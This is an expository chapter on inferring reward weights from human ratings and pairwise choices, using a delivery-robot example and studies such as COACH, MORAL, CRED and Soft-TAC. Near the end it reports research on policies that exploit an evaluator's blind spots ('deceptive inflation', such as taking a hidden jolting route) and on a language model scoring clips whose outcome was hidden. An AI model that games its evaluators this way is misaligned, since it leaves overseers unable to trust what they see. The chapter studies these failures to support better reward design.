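An expert who likes a run overall may score it too highly on every objective. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of a soldier's intelligence, physique and character agreed more closely than he thought plausible.

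Take the delivery robot's brisk and slow runs again, which the laboratory rated 7.2 and 9.2 overall. Suppose the laboratory's expert moves each component score halfway towards her overall rating:

| Run | Speed, deserved | Speed, given | Smoothness, deserved | Smoothness, given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 8 | 7.6 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Slow | 6 | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 |

The slow run now seems as fast as the brisk one. The engineer still gets the right weights for the laboratory, because 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for smoothness also reproduce the overall ratings from these scores. But when he reuses the scores for the sandwich shop, whose weights are 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for smoothness, the slow run wins by 8.0 to 7.5. With the deserved scores, it would have lost by 6.8 to 7.8.

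The halo effect also makes the weights less certain by making the component scores more alike. If two objectives are unrelated and equally important, moving each score halfway towards the overall rating produces a correlation of 0.6 between them. The scores also vary less, and because of both changes the engineer needs two and a half times as many runs to estimate the weights as precisely.

A high correlation between the scores for two objectives doesn't prove a halo effect. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, but correct answers are usually more helpful. Having different people score different objectives keeps one person's general impression from affecting all the scores. Another remedy is to score all the runs for speed before anyone scores them for smoothness. The experiment with the three attributes supports judging one attribute at a time, but it measured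 accuracy, not the halo effect. If the robot has a clock, speed can be measured without a rater.

### Standards that rise with the robot

As a robot improves, the expert rating it may come to expect more. Kharyal and colleagues point to research on patients' reports of fatigue and quality of life, where such a change in internal standards is called response shift. The table shows how it can affect the weights. The expert rates two runs in an early session and two in a later one, after the robot has learned a faster route.

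| Session | Minutes | Jolts | Fixed standards | Standards 1 point stricter in session 2 | Compared with the session's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 6 | 6 | +1 |
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| **Inferred points per minute** | | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Inferred points per jolt** | | | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the expert's standards stay fixed, a jolt is as bad as four minutes of delay. If she becomes one point stricter between sessions, a jolt seems as bad as eight minutes. If she rates each run only against the others in its session, time gets no weight, and the robot will accept any delay to avoid a kerb. The weight on jolts is correct in all three cases because both sessions included runs with and without a jolt. The errors affect the weight of whatever improved during training, which here is time.

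The remedy is to show some old runs again. If the expert sees the smooth fourteen-minute run in the second session and has become one point stricter, she rates it 5. The smooth ten-minute run gets 7 in the same session, and the difference of 2 points over four minutes gives the correct weight of 0.5. The engineer can then fit a separate constant for each session:

Rating = constant for the session − a × minutes − b × jolts

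If the ratings are noisy, repeating one run is not enough to measure how much an expert's standards changed between two sessions. When the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated change has a standard error of √(2/n) points, where n is the number of repeated runs, so eight repeats bring it down to half a point. The repeated runs should be unremarkable, because an expert who recognises a run may simply repeat her old rating.

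Kharyal and colleagues propose changing the categories during training. At first, when most runs are poor, the scale has several categories for poor runs so that the expert can distinguish between them. As the robot improves, these merge into a single "low quality" category, and any run outside the existing range gets a new category. This keeps the categories matched to the quality of the current runs, and the ranking loss still works when they change because it uses only the order. But changing the categories doesn't correct for an expert who calls a run "acceptable" today after calling it "good" last month. The researchers tested the method with simulated ratings, which came from a program whose standards never shift. Their human participants rated a fixed collection of clips, so no robot was improving while they watched.

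### Feedback on progress

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found something close to the seemingly extreme case in the last column of the table. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock.

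The dog did not actually learn. In the first two rounds, it behaved badly (straight through the green), acceptably (around the green by a long route) or well (around it by the shortest route), depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the long route. The researchers compared the feedback on its first step:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback | Median feedback |
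|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had behaved badly before it and to punish the same step otherwise. A reward model fitted to this feedback would have to give the same action two different values.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

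Advantage = expected reward after this action − expected reward under the current policy

For the delivery robot, a run worth 6 points would earn +3 while the robot averages 3 points and −2 once it averages 8. The experiment only partly fits this idea. Dogs that had always taken the long route were doing as well as before, so their advantage was about zero, yet they received the most negative feedback. Participants seem to have compared the dogs with the ideal route as well as with their past behavior.

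The researchers' remedy is an algorithm called COACH, which treats the feedback as an advantage and uses it to adjust the policy directly:

Change in policy = step size × feedback × gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability

In COACH, a trainer's praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. The method treats this feedback as the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the robot's current behaviour. The advantage shrinks to zero as the robot adopts the better action, so the trainer can stop praising behaviour that has become routine. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. But COACH produces no reward function, so it doesn't help an engineer decide how heavily to penalise a jolt.

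When ratings are used to infer weights, it is better if the expert can't compare a run with the agent's past behaviour. The engineer can prevent this by shuffling runs from early and late in training and not revealing which are which. The instructions may matter too. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a dog, and a good trainer encourages improvement. An expert asked to rate how good a delivery was has less reason to encourage improvement.

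### Kind and tired raters

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people training a simulated robot gave more praise than criticism. If an expert rates every run one point too high, only the constant in the formula changes. If she compresses all her ratings into the upper half of the scale, every weight is halved but the ratios between them stay the same, so a jolt still counts as much as four minutes.

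Being lenient only with the worst runs changes the trade-off. In the least-squares example, runs A to D earned 10, 8, 6 and 4. An expert unwilling to give less than 6 would rate them 10, 8, 6 and 6. The fitted weights become 0.25 per minute and 1.5 per jolt, so a jolt is worth six minutes instead of four. The engineer can correct this by treating the expert's lowest rating as "6 or less". Runs A, B and C then determine the original weights of 0.5 and 2, and run D is consistent with them.

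Generous ratings are riskier when people rate single moments and the robot adds up the scores. If every ordinary second earns a small positive score, a longer delivery earns a higher total. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which robots trained this way fell into positive reward cycles. For instance, a robot praised each time it turns towards the door can earn more by turning away and back again.

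A tired expert makes more random errors. If she gives every fifth run a 7 without looking, all the weights shrink by a fifth, but their ratios stay the same. Tiredness does more harm if she misses small faults first, because the weight on a slight tilt of the parcel then falls more than the weight on a crash. If she rates the runs in the order of training, her least careful ratings fall on the best runs, where fine distinctions matter most. Rating the runs in random order spreads the errors evenly, and having her rate the same runs at the start and end of a session shows whether the errors grow.

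There is little direct evidence of how tired raters get. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, but this could be because the trainers see less to correct. In Kharyal and colleagues' sessions of about an hour, participants rated the mental demand at 2.29 and how hurried they felt at 1.71 on a seven-point scale. They rated their own success at 4.86, so they found the work easier to do than to do well. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of research on learning from preferences from 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

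Raters have less to remember when clips are shorter. Miller reports that people could repeat about nine zeros and ones after hearing them once, but only about five one-syllable words. A ten-minute delivery with a dozen incidents may well be more than a rater can remember. Clips can also be too short, because raters need time to understand what is happening. Christiano and colleagues found that this took a while in very short clips, whereas for longer ones the rating time grew in proportion to the length. They therefore chose the shortest clips for which rating time was proportional to length.

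People rating single moments as they happen also react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more by the time the feedback arrived. Their algorithm, COACH, compensates by applying the feedback to an earlier decision.

Short clips are good for judging a single objective but can hide a trade-off. A five-second clip can show a delivery robot jolting over a kerb, but not that this saved four minutes. To learn how the expert weighs jolts against delivery time, the engineer has to show or tell the expert how long the whole delivery took.

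## Ratings compared with pairwise choices

An expert who rates one run at a time has to keep her standards steady. If she picks the better of two runs shown side by side, she needs no scale, and becoming stricter makes no difference because it affects both runs equally. Many researchers therefore prefer choices to ratings, arguing that people make relative judgments better than absolute ones.

White and colleagues object that one choice contains at most one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the chosen run was, and an expert who watches two terrible deliveries can't report that both were terrible.

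### What one answer shows about the weights

Engineers usually interpret choices with the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who described it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

For a weighted sum, this is the formula used earlier to fit weights to choices and component scores. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the constant 13 in the delivery robot's formula cancels out.

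Suppose the expert compares a ten-minute run with one jolt, worth 6 points, and a smooth run of twelve minutes, worth 7. The model gives a 73% probability that she picks the smooth run. If she picks it and has made no mistake, then with a points per minute and b points per jolt,

b > 2a

A jolt is worth more than two minutes, but it could be three or thirty. If she instead rates the runs 6 and 7,

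b − 2a = 1

The equation rules out far more pairs of weights than the inequality does, but it doesn't narrow the range of possible exchange rates between jolts and minutes. Weights of 0.5 and 2 and weights of 0.1 and 1.2 both fit it, but the first pair makes a jolt worth four minutes and the second makes it worth twelve. Ratings show their advantage when there is a third run. If she rates a smooth ten-minute run 8, then 2a = 1, and the weights must be 0.5 and 2. Choosing that run over the other two would show only that she dislikes delays and jolts.

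The engineer can use the expert's choices to estimate how much better one run is than another if the expert is inconsistent. When she picks the smooth run in 73% of many similar comparisons, the model gives a difference of 1 point. If she always picks it, the engineer has to lengthen the smooth run until her choice changes.

Whether choices are more informative than ratings therefore depends on how much steadier people are when they compare. Suppose the expert's impression of each run has a noise of 1 point, and she chooses the run that seems better. If the runs are almost equally good, one choice provides about 64% as much information about their difference as two ratings do. If they differ by 4 points, it provides about 2%, because her answer is nearly certain in advance. For similar runs, a choice becomes more informative than two ratings if viewing the runs side by side cuts the noise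 by more than a fifth. But the engineer can also compare each rating with all the others, as long as the expert's standards stay the same.

### A direct test with 20 people

White and colleagues had 20 people try both formats. Seven taught a simulated robot to run, seven taught one to swim, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of them, in random order.

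Participants gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 choices a minute. Each choice involved two clips, so they got through more clips when choosing, about 17 a minute. The only ratings available were "good" and "bad", so a rating, like a choice, contained at most one bit. The study therefore can't test the argument that ratings carry more information per answer.

In running and swimming, robots trained on ratings did about as well as robots trained on choices, or better. Results varied widely between people, and one participant's ratings produced a runner that scored below −10 when most scored above 20. Both formats produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the one from ratings looked better. Participants found choosing more demanding and discouraging than rating, but they liked the two formats equally. All three tasks had one main goal, so the study provides little evidence about how well either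 format captures a trade-off.

### Choosing with a slider

A slider lets the expert show how strongly she prefers one run. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, model its position as

Slider = (reward of A − reward of B) / (α × largest possible difference)

The slider's position runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. α describes how readily a person moves the slider to the end. At α = 1, she does so only for the largest possible difference, and at α = 0.7, for any difference at least 70% as large.

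If the delivery robot's best run is the fast, smooth one and its worst is the rushed one, the largest difference is 7 points. An expert with α = 1 who compares the smooth twelve-minute run with the ten-minute run that has a jolt moves the slider to 1/7, or 0.14. Since the largest difference is 2a + 3b, the engineer solves (b − 2a) / (2a + 3b) = 1/7 and finds that a jolt is worth four minutes. But if the expert's α is 0.7, she moves the slider to 0.20, and an engineer who assumes α = 1 will conclude that a jolt is worth 6.2 minutes. Wilde and colleagues therefore estimate α along with the weights.

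One study compared a slider with choices that included an "about equal" option, using simulated driving with ten features. It scored how closely the direction of the inferred weights matched the true direction, with 1 being a perfect match. After 20 questions chosen to be informative, the slider scored 0.86 and choices scored 0.77. The simulations assumed a noise of 0.1 in the slider's position, but pilot trials with people suggested 0.35.

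In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, a robot served a drink. Participants cared about things like its speed and whether it carried the drink over a pan. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later answers significantly better than ten choices did, but those later answers also came from a slider, which may have favoured the slider model. When participants watched the robot's best run under the inferred weights, they were no more satisfied with the result from the slider than with the one from choices. They also found choosing slightly easier than using the slider.

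### MORAL: rewards from demonstrations, weights from choices

Sometimes several experts can each demonstrate one part of a task, but nobody has decided how to balance the parts. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. For each expert, a network learns to distinguish the expert's runs from those of a policy that is learning to imitate the expert, and this network supplies the reward. One person then answers pairwise questions, and the answers determine the weights between these rewards.

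MORAL keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. At first, all nonnegative weights up to a fixed overall size are equally plausible. Each answer updates the distribution:

P(weights | answers) ∝ P(weights) × Π P(answer | weights)

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of an answer. The robot trains with the average weights, the person answers another question, and the cycle repeats.

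Suppose a dispatcher has demonstrated fast deliveries and a laboratory technician has demonstrated smooth ones. Run A scores 1.0 on the dispatcher's reward and 0.2 on the technician's, while run B scores 0.4 and 0.9. The weights on the two rewards are equally likely to be 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.8. If a person choosing between the runs picks B, the probability that the technician's reward has the larger weight rises from 50% to 59%. Ten such answers would raise it to 98%.

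If both rewards were ten times as large, a single answer would raise the probability to 97%, and one mistaken answer could do lasting damage. MORAL therefore divides each expert's reward by the average total earned by the policy that imitates that expert.

To choose a question, MORAL gives each candidate pair of runs a score:

Score = min(average P(A chosen), average P(B chosen))

The averages cover all the weights that are still plausible. A pair scores 0.1 if MORAL assigns one answer a 90% probability, and 0.5 if it assigns both answers equal probability. The aim is to rule out many weights whichever run the person picks. However, two identical runs also score 0.5, even though the answer would not help rule out any weights. The information rule described earlier avoids this problem. MORAL also considers only random pairs of runs from its current training, so it can miss useful comparisons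 involving runs that the robot never produces.

In one test, a robot on a small grid could rescue six people or spend time at a fire extinguisher. A program answered each question by choosing between two runs, preferring the one that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties. With 25 questions, MORAL's robot saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of the 75 steps at the extinguisher. With 1,000 questions, Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns one reward from choices alone, produced a robot that saved 5.6 people and spent 12 steps there. But MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made reward for using the extinguisher, so the number of questions isn't a fair measure of the total effort.

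In a second test, the robot had to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles without breaking vases. The program preferred runs whose mix of the three jobs was closest to a target such as 3:1:1. With 25 questions for each target, most of the trained robots came close to their target mix. Questions chosen using the score worked better than randomly chosen ones, even when 30% of the answers to the score's questions were random and the answers to the randomly chosen questions were all correct.

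Peschl and colleagues also tested an adversarial program that always chose the run with more broken vases. The robot still learned to break fewer vases, because both sets of demonstrations avoided them and the weights couldn't be negative. By the same logic, a person couldn't use pairwise choices to correct a bad habit that all the demonstrators shared.

### Designing the scene as well as the pair

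If every long path on the campus is also rough, comparing real deliveries may not separate the weight on minutes from the weight on jolts. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using imagined scenes. The software draws varied sets of weights from the current distribution, plans the best run for each, and picks the pair of runs whose comparison should provide the most information. An outer search repeats this in other scenes, for example with gravel in place of grass, and keeps the scene with the most informative pair.

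They tested CRED on 25 people, who made six choices per task with each of three methods. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table and had to avoid electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The table shows the median correlation between the inferred reward and the one the researchers intended:

| Method | Coffee | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
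| Random runs in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Runs based on the current best estimate, in one scene | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random scenes in the coffee task. Participants also reported a lower workload with CRED and rated its pairs easier to judge, at 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random scenes and 5 for the single scene.

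Six pairwise choices allow only 64 patterns of answers, so they can't determine four or five weights precisely. The correlation can still be high if one weight matters much more than the rest, as electronics did in the coffee task. The researchers also told participants what to prefer, so participants didn't have to work out a trade-off of their own. Nobody in the study rated single runs, and designed scenes might help with ratings just as much as with choices.

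### A loss that gives up on some choices

Reward models usually learn from choices by minimising cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the expert's choice. Muslimani and colleagues propose an alternative called Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

Loss = 1 − average of tanh(α × (reward of chosen run − reward of rejected run))

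The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. The two losses differ most when the reward model strongly disagrees with the expert. In the table, "pull" is how much the loss falls for each point that training adds to the chosen run's lead, with α at 1:

| Predicted lead of the chosen run | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0 points | 0.50 | 1.00 |
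| −5 points | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

A mistaken choice keeps pulling the weights in the wrong direction under cross-entropy, but has almost no effect on them under Soft-TAC. The drawback is that a correct choice also has almost no effect under Soft-TAC if the model gets it badly wrong. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, mistakes don't change which reward function is best, as long as the expert is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair.

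This tolerance discards information about how strong a preference is. If the expert picks the smooth run 73% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when the rewards differ by 1 point. Soft-TAC keeps falling as the difference grows, so it treats a slight preference much like an overwhelming one.

In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task from the weight-tuning study, the researchers fitted eight weights to one person's 148 choices. Agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts with the Soft-TAC weights and 50% with the cross-entropy weights, but the difference was not significant. The Soft-TAC weights did significantly better than those participants had tuned without the coefficient, and about as well as those tuned with it.

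For Reacher and Hopper, they converted ratings collected by Kharyal and colleagues into pairwise choices. This produced an average of 9,900 pairs per person for Reacher and 5,700 for Hopper, more than anyone could judge one by one in an hour. Soft-TAC's average returns were −23.3 on Reacher and 1,011 on Hopper, compared with −30.6 and 991 for cross-entropy. Neither difference was significant. R4, which used the ratings directly, had reached −27.7 and 1,410, although the training set-ups differed.

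Soft-TAC had a clear advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and fitted only the weight for progress along the track, keeping the others fixed. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 and an average lap of 277.7 seconds, while Soft-TAC gave 7.0 and 270.7 seconds. Because lap time decided every label, neither weight measures how a person would trade one objective against another. An engineer therefore has less reason to choose Soft-TAC for estimating how many minutes a jolt is worth than for making a car fast.

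### When the expert can't choose

An expert comparing two runs may find one better on speed, the other better on smoothness, and neither better overall. Most methods discard such a pair or force a choice. Drago and colleagues add the answers "equal" and "incomparable", and use them to learn several unknown objectives from comparisons alone.

Their model gives each of the four answers a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The scores for the two clear preferences depend on the total difference across the objectives. The score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of those differences:

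Score = γ × √(number of objectives) × standard deviation of the differences + β

The number γ describes how sensitive the expert is to conflict, and β describes how readily she calls runs incomparable. The brisk delivery is 2 points better than the slow one on speed and 2 points worse on smoothness. With γ at 0.5, β at 0 and a score of 0.5 for "equal", the probability that she answers "incomparable" is 53%. For two identical runs it is 22%, and "equal" is the most likely answer. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry model gives each run a 50% chance of being preferred.

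Even with unlimited data, the comparisons would identify the total reward but leave some facts about the objectives unknown. With two objectives, they would not show which is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would fit equally well. The engineer must also know the number of objectives in advance. The result is mainly theoretical, and the researchers illustrate it on a small grid. It assumes that an answer of "incomparable" reflects a real conflict, but a tired expert might use it to skip a hard question.

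### Matching the format to the task

For short clips of a task with one clear goal, the evidence favors ratings over pairwise choices. White and colleagues' participants gave ratings faster than choices and found them easier, and the robots trained on ratings performed at least as well. R4 also beat the choice-based methods on most of its simulated tasks.

For setting a few weights between known objectives, the evidence favours pairwise choices, as long as software selects or designs the pairs. CRED obtained useful weights from six answers per person, and MORAL from 25 simulated answers. Neither comparison included ratings, so the results may be due more to the careful selection of pairs than to the choice format. A slider is worth adding if the engineer needs to predict the expert's preferences closely, but the studies with people don't show that it produces better behaviour.

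Choices should also help when two runs are close in quality, because a rater may put both in the same category. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and refining the reward with choices later. These choices may be slow, since participants in the running task, where many clips looked alike, took at least twice as long to choose between clips as to rate one.

It is less clear which format suits ten-minute deliveries, because the expert would have to remember the first recording while watching the second, which may cancel the benefit of comparing. Tung and colleagues instead drew each route as arrows on a picture of the scene, so participants could see both routes at a glance. Language model developers often collect pairwise choices, but none of these studies compared ratings with choices on written responses.

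## When the resulting weights can be trusted

Weights fitted to experts' ratings or choices can reproduce every answer and still produce a robot that the experts dislike. This is less likely if the features cover what the experts care about, they can see the outcome, their preferences fit a weighted sum, the rated runs resemble what the trained robot does, and the experts agree on the trade-off.

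### Missing features

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes brushes past pedestrians. The expert takes off 1 point each time, but no feature counts these close passes. The quick routes on this campus are crowded:

| Run | Minutes | Jolts | Close passes (not recorded) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

She still takes off half a point per minute and two per jolt. Least squares on minutes and jolts gives a perfect fit, with the correct weight of 2 for jolts but a weight of 0 for time. Each extra minute costs half a point, but it also comes with half a close pass fewer, which gains half a point. In general, with the other recorded features held fixed,

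Inferred weight = true weight + missing feature's weight × its change per unit of this feature

Here the inferred penalty for time is 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0. A robot trained with these weights would accept any delay to avoid a kerb, and it would still pass close to people because the reward doesn't penalise that. If a close pass lowered the rating by 1.5 points, the inferred penalty for time would be negative and the robot would gain reward by taking longer.

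If close passes were unrelated to minutes and jolts, the other weights would be right on average, but training could still make the robot ruder. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies a reward that always increases with some attributes and omits others that compete for the same resources. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. So if squeezing past someone saves even a second, the highest-reward policy does it every time.

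A reward can omit some features without harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A reward that ignores the kitchen never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. By the same criterion, ignoring both the bedroom and the kitchen is harmful, because the reward then ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, the omitted features must not be worth more in total than any single included feature.

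In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of leaving relevant information out of a learned reward's input. They used a simulated task in which a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. A program chose between pairs of runs using the task's true reward, and a neural network learned a reward from the choices. An arm trained on this learned reward succeeded in 97% of attempts when the network's input included information about the food, and in 4% when it didn't. Without the food information, the network put too much weight on the distance from spoon to mouth, so the arm reached the mouth but spilled the food. The task was still possible without that information, since an arm trained with the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts.

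Recording everything can also do harm. In Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, joint angles and speeds have no effect on the true reward. The trained arm did better as the researchers removed more of them from the network's input. Park and Collins found that an irrelevant outcome did only modest harm, but they measured how well the reward predicted choices, while the harm in Reacher appeared after training.

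An engineer can look for missing features by checking how well the known ones explain the expert's judgements. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) builds this check into the robot, which considers how well its features can explain a person's input when deciding how to use that input. But such a check would miss the close passes, because the fit was perfect. A better check is to show the expert two runs with the same minutes and jolts and ask whether she would rate them equally. If she wouldn't, her reason identifies the missing feature.

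Sometimes nobody can write a formula for that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches it by guiding the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is absent, for example from right beside a pedestrian to several metres away. The algorithm learns the feature from these movements and adds it to the reward. This took less data and generalised better than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations.

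A feature can also be in the formula but get little attention while the expert is teaching. *Asking Smarter Questions* detects such features from how much they vary across a person's demonstrations. It then discards what the demonstrations suggested about those features' weights and keeps the rest as a starting point for pairwise questions. In simulation, this improved results by 13% after five questions. Telling people which feature to watch also helped in a study with 12 participants. But in simulations with one neglected feature, results with this instruction peaked early and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

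### Outcomes the expert can't see

The reward may include every feature that matters and still get bad weights because the expert can't see one of them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains a small study of what people can judge from video. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips from 22 simulated tasks on five-point scales, one for completion (was the task done?) and one for naturalness (was it done in the way the rater expected?). Where both had rated the same clip, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The researchers also compared the completion ratings with each benchmark's own score:

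| Benchmark | Clips | Correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (handling objects) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple robots) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

These figures are rough. Agreement between raters was measured on only 24 shared clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the naturalness figure of 0.54 runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, which overlaps the interval for completion. The interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76. Both raters also knew the purpose of the study, though not which method had produced each clip.

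The two lowest correlations probably have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were too generous. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right place. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much stricter than the benchmark. They gave the lowest possible naturalness rating 70 times out of 73 and reported high confidence in all 73 ratings. The benchmark's reward seems to be at fault here, because hand-written policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place earned a comparable reward. A low correlation between ratings and a measured score therefore doesn't show which of them is wrong.

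Raters may not know when they have missed something. On a scale from 0 to 1, high-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.19 on average, medium-confidence ones by 0.32 and low-confidence ones by 0.27. The differences are uncertain, but they don't support rechecking only the ratings marked least confident. Using a language model instead of a person doesn't solve the problem. On the best policies, Claude Opus 5 differed from the benchmark by about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. It also scored clips where the camera view hid the outcome, and the researchers found this only when they looked at the clips themselves.

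Training makes the errors from an expert's blind spots worse. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that a policy trained on judgements of runs the expert can only partly see maximises how good the runs look to her. Suppose the delivery robot's camera doesn't show a jolt on a back road that saves two minutes. The road gains 1 point for time and loses 2 for the jolt, so the expert would reject it if she knew, but in the video it looks 1 point better. The policy therefore takes the road, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. The opposite failure is overjustification, where the policy gives up real reward to make its good behaviour visible, such as by stopping to show the parcel to the camera. A policy that looks as good as possible but isn't the best one has at least one of these faults.

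To test whether the expert misses jolts when she rates from video, the engineer can have her rate 20 runs from the video alone and again a week later with the jolt sensor's readings on the screen. If her ratings of the runs with jolts fall by more than her ratings usually vary when she rates the same run twice, she needs the readings for every run.

### Preferences that no weights can express

Suppose three policies have the following scores for speed and smoothness, each on a scale from 0 to 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With weights of w and 1 − w, their rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest reward. An expert could still rate it highest if the task is delivering glassware, because the fast policy would break the glassware and the smooth one would take until the next day.

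The fit won't warn the engineer. If she rates the balanced policy 8 and the other two 3, least squares reproduces all three ratings exactly:

Rating = 53 − 50 × speed − 50 × smoothness

This formula predicts a rating of 53 for a robot that is as slow and rough as possible. If the engineer rules out negative weights, both weights become 0 and every policy gets the same reward.

*The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computing work on drones, proves that a weighted sum can select only some of the achievable combinations of scores, whatever the weights. If every achievable combination were plotted and a rubber band stretched around the points, a weighted sum could select only the points that touch the band. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same limit in experiments, where eleven sets of weights failed to recover the whole frontier of best trade-offs,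 particularly where it curved inward. The learning algorithm also lost some solutions it had already found, so the frontier's shape was not the only problem.

The limit matters less if the expert cares about averages over many deliveries. A robot that alternates between the first two policies averages 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than the balanced policy's 0.45. The balanced policy is worth having when each delivery must be acceptable by itself.

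Decision analysts use the term preferential independence for a related condition. A group of objectives is preferentially independent of the rest if the expert's trade-offs within the group stay the same whatever happens to the others. This fails if she would accept a jolt to save four minutes when the parcel is a book, but not when it is a vase. The engineer can then add an interaction term:

Reward = 13 − 0.5 × minutes − 1 × jolts − 4 × jolts × fragile

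The last feature is 1 for a vase and 0 for a book. A jolt counts as much as two minutes when the parcel is a book and ten when it is a vase. A weighted sum fitted to equal numbers of both would count a jolt as six minutes for every parcel. Five features form ten pairs, and the interaction term for each pair would need its own weight, so the engineer should add only the interactions that the expert mentions or that a test reveals.

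If there are at least three objectives and every pair is preferentially independent of the rest, then under some technical conditions the expert's preferences fit a sum in which each feature has its own curve. A weighted sum also requires the curves to be straight lines. Curves can solve the problem of the balanced policy. Adding the square roots of the scores gives that policy a total of 1.34, while the other two policies each get 1. A threshold is a simple kind of curve. If a delivery becomes much less useful after fifteen minutes, the engineer can add "minutes beyond fifteen" as a feature with its own weight.

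To test for both problems, the engineer asks the expert how many minutes a jolt is worth on a six-minute trip, on a twenty-minute trip and with a vase on board. If the answers differ by more than the expert's usual inconsistency, a single set of weights is wrong for some deliveries. The expert may also refuse to answer. Drago and colleagues point out that a model with a single reward always ranks any two runs, and that even von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the standard theory of such preferences, questioned whether people can always rank their options.

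Another option is to judge each policy by its worst shortfall, a rule known as weighted Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev):

Score = −(largest value of weight × (best possible − achieved))

With weights of 1, the worst shortfalls of the three policies are 1, 1 and 0.55, so the rule picks the balanced one. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this rule to improve the software that surrounds language-model agents, but notes that reaching such points matters only when the objectives conflict. By the end of one of its searches, a single candidate was best on both objectives. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, the rule found several solutions that weighted sums had missed, but not all of them. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the several nonlinear rules it tried with PPO consistently made performance worse, because they violate assumptions behind the way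 PPO limits its updates.

### Pass/fail tests in place of weights

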